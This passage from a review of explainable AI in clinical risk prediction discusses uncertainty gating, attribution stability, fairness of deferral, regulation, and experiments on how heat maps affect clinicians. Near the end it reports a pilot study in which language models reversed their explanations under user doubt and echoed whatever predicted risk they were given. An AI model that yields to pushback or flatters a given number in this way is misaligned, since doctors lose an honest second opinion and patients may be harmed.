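At a lactate of 8, the model predicts a risk of 73%. At 12, it predicts 95%, which may be right, but no training patient supports it. With the earlier typing error of 45 instead of 4.5, the prediction is almost 100%. A confidence score based on distance from 50% therefore rises as the record gets further from the training data.

Kompa and colleagues argue that a model's uncertainty should rise on unfamiliar data, and report that ensembles have given good uncertainty estimates in such cases. But the regressions in an ensemble of models like this one might all predict a high risk, since each would extend its own upward slope.

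The explanation would make the error harder to notice. SHAP would correctly list lactate as the main reason every time, and that reason would make medical sense. The list would pass tests of faithfulness and stability, and a confidence gate would let it through. If the list included the patient's values, a doctor would probably question a lactate of 45, but a lactate of 12 would look like good evidence for the 95% prediction.

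### Unstable reasons as a warning

If confidence misses some errors, the explanation might provide a second warning. Adejumobi and Adeniya (2026), in *Decision-Calibrated Explainable AI for Reliability-Aware Clinical Predictions*, tested this idea on predictions of in-hospital death, using intensive care records from MIMIC-IV. Their software makes small random changes and measures how much the prediction and the attributions move. It combines the two results into one of three instructions for the doctor: accept the prediction, accept it with caution, or defer. The work is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

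Adejumobi and Adeniya compared three types of model on 13,074 test patients and measured how stable the explanations were for 1,000 of them. For logistic regression, predictions with more stable explanations were consistently more accurate. The boosted trees' explanations often stayed stable when the predictions were wrong. For the neural network, unstable explanations did not consistently go with wrong predictions. They conclude that how useful stability is as a warning depends on the type of model, and that a stable explanation alone is not enough reason to trust a prediction.

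Even the good result for logistic regression may have little to do with the explanations. Small changes to a record mostly flip predictions that were already close to the cut-off, so unstable predictions would tend to be wrong more often anyway. To show that the attributions add information, a study would need to compare patients with the same predicted risk and prediction stability.

False alarms are another problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable attributions in 52 of them, meaning that closely correlated inputs can swap places in the importance ranking even when the prediction stays correct. Six of the nine datasets it classes as healthcare-related were affected, though one of those nine is about software defects. A doctor warned every time systolic and diastolic blood pressure swapped places would soon ignore the warnings.

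The warning may also depend on the method used to explain the prediction. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) compared medical image networks and found that changing the attribution method changed which diseases had the most stable explanations, even with the same network and training. A hospital that switched methods might therefore warn doctors about different patients. Doctors would probably get no warning about the patient with a lactate of 12, because both the prediction and the reasons given for it are stable.

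### Who would lose explanations

Using the same threshold for everyone can still affect groups very differently. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) measured this in the preprint *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, using a US telephone survey of 442,067 people. They used models to identify respondents who had ever had a heart attack, which is screening for past disease, not prognosis. They applied conformal prediction with a target error rate of 10% and counted a case as deferred when the software could rule out neither answer.

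The software deferred 3.5% of people aged 18 to 39 and 58.6% of those aged 60 or over. A hospital that withheld explanations for deferred cases would withhold them about 17 times as often in the older group. When the software did give an older person a single answer, it was wrong 44% of the time. The 10% error rate held on average only because the software was almost never wrong about younger people.

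Setting the cut-off separately for each combination of age and sex brought the error rate to 10% in every group. But it raised the share of older people deferred from 58.6% to 71.2%. With this model, the hospital could make answers for older people more reliable only by giving fewer of them a single answer.

Sicker patients have their predictions withheld more often, partly because their predicted risks are more likely to fall in the range the software treats as uncertain. If 10% of patients die and the software withholds predictions between 30% and 70%, every patient whose prediction is withheld has a predicted risk at least three times the average. Most healthier patients have predicted risks far below 30% and keep their explanations, as do a few of the very sickest, whose predicted risks are above 70%.

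Riley and colleagues note that risk estimates are more uncertain for people with uncommon combinations of characteristics, because the development data include few people like them. A good measure of epistemic uncertainty should flag these patients, and so should flag minority groups more often wherever the data under-represent them. Older patients with several illnesses may also be affected. *Predicting individual patient and hospital-level discharge using machine learning* reports lower accuracy for patients over 80 and for those with many other conditions. The study did not measure withholding, but a good confidence score would be lower where a model is less accurate, so more predictions would be withheld for these patients.

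A poor score can harm sicker patients in the opposite way, by making their predictions look too certain. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) checked prediction intervals for the course of Alzheimer's disease. Across all patients, the intervals contained the true value as often as promised, but in 57 of 68 comparisons they contained it less often than promised for the high-risk group. The shortfall averaged 6.1 percentage points for groups defined by clinical risk and zero for those defined by sex, age, education or race. A gate based on the width of these intervals would allow explanations for some high-risk patients' predictions that it should have withheld.

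Withholding predictions can also widen the accuracy gap between groups among the predictions that remain. In one text task that Jones and colleagues studied, withholding half of all predictions raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. To test whether the starting gap alone explained this, they compared the real models with a hypothetical one that kept the same numbers of right and wrong predictions but chose which to keep without regard to group. The real models did considerably worse for the worst groups. Measuring confidence with Monte Carlo dropout gave similar results.

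Withholding did help every group when Jones and colleagues trained the models to be about equally accurate for all groups. That training requires the developer to know which groups matter and to have them labelled in the data. A hospital may know its patients' ages, but it could easily overlook a group such as patients with fluid but no chest tube.

If the explanation of an 85-year-old's predicted risk would change every time the model was retrained, a doctor may be better off without it. In that case, the unfairness is that the model has learned so little about patients like this one, and showing the explanation would not fix that. But a confidence threshold also withholds some stable explanations, and when it withholds more of them from one group, doctors treating that group have fewer explanations to check.

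### What the law requires

*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examines how UK law treats withholding predictions more often for some groups than others. It compares software that hides uncertain predictions with software that shows them beside a yellow warning flag. Its cases are consumer credit and reoffending, but the argument applies to medicine to some extent. Even if the same entropy threshold applies to everyone, using it may still be unlawful discrimination under the Equality Act 2010 if it sends one protected group to unaided human judgment more often.

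They think both designs carry this risk, but that the flag is easier to defend as proportionate because the decision-maker still sees the prediction. They leave open whether the flag improves decisions. Kompa and colleagues likewise say that a model can abstain without hiding its output, since abstaining is meant to prompt the doctor to look again. Of the three policies described earlier for patients with uncertain predictions, hiding both the predicted risk and the reasons for it is therefore the hardest to defend if it mainly affects one group.

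The EU's AI Act contains a right to an explanation, but it covers few clinical models. In the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies to decisions that rely on the high-risk systems listed in Annex III and that seriously affect a person. Clinical software that counts as high-risk usually does so because it is a medical device, and Article 86 does not cover systems that are high-risk only for that reason. Annex III does include systems for emergency patient triage and for deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services. Article 86 would therefore probably cover a model that ranks patients arriving at an emergency department, but usually not one that predicts deterioration on a ward. Later amendments can change the scope and the starting dates, so a hospital would need to check the current text.

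Where Article 86 applies, the hospital must clearly explain to the patient the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The article has no exception for uncertain predictions, but it does not require a list of attributions. A hospital could withhold the SHAP chart for patient B and still explain that the model gave a 50% risk, that it was trained on few similar patients, and that the doctor decided on other grounds.

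In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software. Programs that analyse medical images do not qualify. The 2022 guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends a plain-language account of the method, the data and the validation results, along with a note of any missing or unexpected values in the patient's record. The agency has since revised the guidance, but the condition on independent review comes from the statute.

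A gate that hides the explanation but still shows the predicted risk would make this condition harder to meet, because doctors would have the least to review in the most doubtful cases. If the gate also hid the recommendation, the doctor would have nothing from the software to rely on for that patient. Software that fails the condition is not banned, but it loses this exemption from device regulation. A developer who wants to keep the exemption could replace unreliable attributions with the notes suggested earlier about scarce training data and out-of-range values.

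## How explanations affect clinicians when the model is unsure or wrong

Regulators want clinicians to be able to review the basis for a recommendation, hoping they will notice when it is wrong. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in a randomised experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

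### A model with a deliberate bias

The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they saw the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. They assessed two patients without a model's ratings and six with them. For three of those six, the ratings came from a standard model, and for the other three they came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw a heat map of the X-ray for each rating.

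The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes biased models, one of which gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. The heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is a sign of age, not pneumonia, so a clinician who understood the map had a chance to catch the mistake.

On their own, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the model added or took away, with 95% intervals.

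| Model | Ratings only | Ratings with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heat maps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not, but the interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the heat maps did not mitigate the harm. The interval doesn't rule out a modest benefit, however. A gain of 7.2 points would recover more than half of the lost accuracy, though the clinicians would still have done better without the model.

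No one can tell from a heat map over the spine and ribs that the model is using the patient's age. A SHAP list with "age" at the top would have been clearer, but it might not have helped either. Older people get pneumonia more often, so a busy doctor could easily accept age as a good reason.

The experiment concerns confident errors more than uncertain predictions, so a gate based on the model's confidence would probably not have hidden these explanations.

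### Following the model and overruling it

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, report a more encouraging result from two randomised experiments. In one, 113 US radiologists each checked 50 chest X-rays for visible lung lesions. In the other, 48 workers at a Siemens factory each checked 200 pictures of circuit boards for defects. Everyone saw an algorithm's score from 0 to 100, and a randomly chosen group in each experiment also saw a heat map.

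In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lesions or defects that people found and the share of normal images that they judged normal.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
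| Correct outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The heat maps helped the factory workers follow the algorithm more often when it was right and overrule it more often when it was wrong. The radiologists also followed more of the correct outputs, but they overruled fewer of the wrong ones. In their general discussion, Senoner and colleagues nevertheless give both effects as the main reason for the gains, and Hatherley and colleagues repeat this in their defence of post-hoc explanations.

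The radiologists' improvement came entirely from fewer false alarms. They found the same share of lesions with and without heat maps, while the number of normal X-rays they wrongly flagged fell from about 14 to about 10 out of 43.

The published rates also imply that the algorithm was wrong about only five of the 50 X-rays. It missed two of the seven lesions and raised three false alarms. The drop from 57.7% to 50.8% is therefore based on very few images, and a different five might have given a different result. Heat maps can also easily look useful when the algorithm is right about 45 of 50 images, because anything that persuades people to agree with it will raise their scores.

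This matters for uncertain predictions, where the model is right less often. If $q$ is the share of outputs that are correct, and the radiologists' rates stay the same, heat maps change the percentage of X-rays they judge correctly by

$$9.7\,q - 6.9\,(1-q).$$

With heat maps, radiologists followed correct outputs 9.7 percentage points more often and overruled wrong outputs 6.9 points less often. If 90% of outputs are correct, as in the experiment, the net gain is 8.0 points. If 50% are correct, it shrinks to 1.4 points, and below about 42% the heat maps do harm. These figures are only a rough guide, because radiologists might well behave differently if they knew that an output was doubtful. Still, an average benefit measured on a good model can nearly disappear among the cases in which the model is close to guessing.

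### Why the tasks gave different results

The factory workers could check the heat map against a picture of a faultless board shown beside the product, so they could quickly see if the map had marked a normal component. A radiologist has no picture of the same patient's lungs without the suspected lesion. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study had an even harder task, because the right diagnosis depended partly on symptoms and laboratory results that the heat map did not cover.

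Expertise seems to account for less of the benefit of heat maps. Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with people recruited online who had no experience of the work. Heat maps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the factory workers. The researchers had expected experts to benefit because they could compare the explanation with what they knew, but the similar gain among novices suggests that the maps mostly helped by showing people where to look.

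The results of the two clinical experiments conflict less than their conclusions. In both, clinicians did somewhat better with heat maps when the model was mostly right. Accuracy was 1.5 points higher in one experiment, and balanced accuracy was 4.7 points higher in the other. Neither experiment clearly showed that heat maps protected clinicians from the model's errors. Senoner and colleagues suggest that the gain was smaller in the earlier experiment because its clinicians also saw biased explanations, which may have lowered their trust in all explanations. This is plausible, but the participants, tasks and accuracy measures also differed.

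Senoner and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of task and one kind of explanation, and that lesions were more common in their images than in ordinary practice. They think the higher rate of lesions had little effect on the comparison, since both groups saw the same images.

Adding an explanation to a prediction can also help very little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without help, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant, and some of it could have come from practice because the heat map always came last.

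### When the explanation looks right

Doctors often judge an explanation by whether it makes medical sense. Kobayashi, Takamizawa and colleagues (2023), in *Can Physician Judgment Enhance Model Trustworthiness?*, asked whether this judgment helps identify correct predictions. They trained a neural network to predict whether rectal cancer had spread to the pelvic lymph nodes, using MRI scans and 18 items of clinical data from patients at one Japanese hospital. Surgeons need this prediction before they operate, but only laboratory tests after surgery can confirm whether the cancer has spread.

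The explanations were attention maps, which show how much weight the network gave to each part of the scan and each clinical item. A radiologist, a colorectal surgeon and a radiation oncologist scored the maps together without knowing the laboratory results. For the scans, they checked whether the attention fell mainly on the area around the pelvic lymph nodes, where a doctor would look. For the clinical data, they ranked the 18 items by relevance, and the researchers compared that ranking with the network's.

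Agreement was poor. Among the 100 test patients, only 18 scans had attention mainly in the right area, and the two rankings of the clinical items had an average correlation of 0.11. Agreement was also almost unrelated to whether the prediction was correct, with correlations of 0.03 for the scans and −0.03 for the clinical data. With only 100 patients, a weak relation is still possible, since a true correlation of about 0.2 would fit these results, but a strong one is unlikely.

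The researchers then tested whether the experts' agreement scores could improve an uncertainty score. They ran the network on 100 shifted or flipped versions of each scan and measured how much the predicted probability varied. A logistic regression fitted to 60 other patients used this variance to estimate the chance that the prediction was wrong. A second regression used both the variance and the experts' agreement scores.

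| | Variance only | Variance and agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of uncertainty with correct predictions | −0.30 | −0.28 |
| Network's ranking score, all 100 patients | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Highest ranking score when only the least uncertain patients remained | 0.97 | 0.79 |

Adding the experts' agreement improved neither the correlation, where more negative is better, nor the ranking among the least uncertain patients. The 0.97 comes from only 20 patients, so it probably overstates how well the variance performs.

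The network was weak and classified only about 60% of the test patients correctly, when predicting "no spread" for everyone would have been correct for about 57%. With a better network, agreement between the maps and doctors might have meant more. Adding two inputs to a regression fitted to only 60 patients can also make it less accurate, even if those inputs carry some information. The experts' ranking of the clinical items was the same for every patient, although a doctor might reasonably weigh them differently from case to case.

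Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that doctors can judge a prediction by whether its explanation makes medical sense. A surgeon would probably find a prediction more convincing if the map marked the lymph nodes, but for these patients such predictions were no more likely to be correct. Kobayashi and colleagues warn that superficial explanations could lead doctors to rely on uncertain predictions. Their study doesn't test this directly, since no doctor used the maps to make a decision.

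### More trust without better decisions

People can trust a model more without using it any better. In one experiment covered by the imaging review, 118 people who were not medical experts each saw one of three kinds of explanation. Counterfactual images produced more understanding, trust and satisfaction than LIME or a method that traces a prediction back through the network. In another study, 97 clinicians rated heat maps as easy to understand and trustworthy, but such ratings can't show whether the maps would have helped them reach a correct diagnosis.

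An explanation can raise trust even when it contains nothing useful. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which explanations with no information about a recommendation produced about as much self-reported trust as genuine ones. Higher trust helps if doctors had been ignoring a reliable model, but it could make things worse for patient B, on whom equally good models disagree.

Some experiments test explanations only alongside correct advice, so they cannot distinguish better decisions from greater trust in the advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* did this to keep the study short, and notes the problem in its discussion of limitations. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) also limit the claim in their title, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, to correct advice.

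Reviews of the wider field find no consistent effect from explanations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that clinicians did better with AI than without it in 76 of the 87 studies that compared the two. Explanations or statements of uncertainty were included in 53 studies and had both positive and negative effects. The first result is therefore evidence for giving clinicians accurate predictions, but it provides little evidence about the effect of explaining them.

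### What clinicians ask for

For *What Clinicians Want*, researchers interviewed six intensive care clinicians and four emergency clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto in 2019. They asked the intensive care group to imagine a model that warns of a cardiac arrest within the next few minutes. The clinicians regarded a certainty score as a kind of explanation, and suggested using it as a threshold so that the software would report a result only when the model was very certain. Many worried about alarm fatigue, in which staff stop responding to warnings because there are so many.

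This request for fewer alerts supports withholding the whole prediction more than hiding only the reasons for it. That threshold could also suppress important warnings, such as a warning of a 40% risk of cardiac arrest.

The same clinicians wanted to know which inputs had driven a prediction, especially when it conflicted with their own judgement. In emergencies, they had little use for examples of similar patients because they would not have time to study them. At least in these departments, that counts against Zhu and colleagues' proposal to respond to high aleatoric uncertainty by showing a similar patient who had a different outcome. Some clinicians thought similar patients could help with a diagnosis when there was more time.

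Clinicians who want an explanation may still be unable to use it. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers interviewed 13 clinicians in Austria, Italy and Germany about software to detect cachexia early. Cachexia is a dangerous loss of muscle and often fat that can accompany lung cancer. The software was still under development, so the researchers showed the clinicians a SHAP chart for an imaginary patient. The chart listed measurements from a PET/CT scan, such as the size of particular muscles and the amount of fat around the torso.

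Seven of the 13 called an explanation essential, and four said it would be nice to have. But ten said this chart would not let them judge whether the software was right, and only two said it would. Those two were nuclear medicine specialists, who work with such scans every day. The oncologists and palliative care doctors, who would have to discuss the result with the patient, mostly knew the names of the muscles but not what the measurements implied about cachexia.

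The sample is small and the patient was invented, but the problem could affect any model that relies on unfamiliar measurements. An interval around each SHAP value would not have helped these doctors, because they could not have judged whether a large contribution from one muscle made sense.

### Explanations that give way under doubt

Language models can now explain a prediction in plain words and answer a doctor's questions about it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* points out that earlier studies mostly measured whether these models' diagnoses were correct and neglected how their explanations influence doctors.

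*A Pilot Study on Doubt Robustness of LLMs in Clinical Prediction Explanation* (2026) tested how language models respond when a user doubts their answers. The researchers gave each model predictions of death in hospital based on MIMIC-III records, asked it to explain the predicted risk and state whether it agreed, and then challenged its answer. Models trained mainly to follow instructions often reversed their position. Models trained to reason at greater length were more consistent, but their stability was still limited.

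Reversing a prediction would be an improvement if the predicted risk was wrong, so it is useful to compare how often a language model reverses wrong predictions with how often it reverses correct ones. Suppose the rate is 60% in both cases. A doctor who challenges the model then learns nothing from the result about whether the original prediction was correct, although the challenge will feel like a successful check. A doctor with a mistaken hunch could also get the model to withdraw a correct warning by challenging it.

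The pilot also found that the language models relied heavily on the predicted risk they were given, rather than on what had happened to the patient. According to the pilot, this made the explanations less faithful, but following the prediction is not a failure in the sense of faithfulness used for SHAP and LIME. The danger is that a doctor may take an explanation that supports the prediction as a second opinion. If the language model tends to support any number it receives, it would produce an explanation for a 10% risk for patient B as readily as for a 90% risk.

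### Testing selective explanation with doctors

Jabbour et al. and Senoner et al. showed each participant heat maps for either all of the model's outputs or none of them. Neither study varied how much uncertainty the software reported. They also did not test a policy of explaining only the confident predictions, so their results can't show whether doctors would do better under one.

Some studies come close to testing the effect of withholding explanations when the model is unsure. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* compared ways of sharing work between doctors and a model that detects acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung condition, on chest X-rays. The model classified 84.7% of the X-rays correctly, and the doctors 80.8%. In one arrangement, described in the commentary *Collaborative strategies for deploying AI-based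 physician decision support systems*, the model read each X-ray first and passed the uncertain ones to a doctor, which tests withholding predictions rather than explanations.

*Enhancing decision-making in glioblastoma surgery through an explainable human-AI collaboration* uses a model to predict how much of a brain tumour surgeons will be able to remove, a task closer to prognosis. For the predictions that were both least confident and wrong, the SHAP charts were nearly flat, with no input standing out. A surgeon might take a flat chart as a sign that the model had little basis for its prediction. The researchers also compared a human expert, the model and a person using the model on ten new cases. That person saw the predictions and explanations together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

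A direct test would randomly assign doctors to four groups and show them all the same patients and predicted risks. The first group would get no explanations, the second would get them for every patient, and the third would get them only for patients whose predictions had low epistemic uncertainty. The fourth would get explanations for the same number of patients as the third, chosen at random. Half of each group would also see how uncertain every prediction was.

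| Comparison | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Reasons for every patient or for none | Whether explanations help at all |
| Reasons withheld by uncertainty or at random | Whether the choice of patients matters |
| Uncertainty shown or not shown | Whether a plain warning would do as well |

The last comparison is essential because once doctors work out that the software explains only its confident predictions, they will treat an unexplained risk estimate as doubtful. If they then make better decisions, the improvement may come from this doubt rather than from the removal of misleading explanations.

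The study should include patients like A and patients like B with the same predicted risk, and it should score decisions about both fairly. The researchers could ask doctors for their own estimate of each patient's risk and average the squared difference between that estimate and the outcome, counting death as 1 and survival as 0. Suppose half of all patients like A die. A doctor who estimates 50% for each of them scores 0.25. If a persuasive list of reasons raises the doctor's estimates to 80%, the score worsens to 0.34, even though the doctor may feel better informed. The researchers would record trust separately.

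Studies could also include a group that gets false explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a small version of this. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the contributions among the inputs and showed clinicians the result without telling them. If clinicians given shuffled explanations did as well as those given the real ones, the content of the explanations could not be what helped.

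Such a study would have to be large. With 457 clinicians who each saw three biased ratings, Jabbour and colleagues could estimate the effect of heat maps only to within about 5 percentage points. Narrowing that to 2 points would take roughly 2,800 clinicians, or far more cases each. Senoner and colleagues' radiologists each judged 50 X-rays, spending about 10 seconds on each image, but a doctor who has to read a patient's record and estimate the chance of death would need much longer per case.
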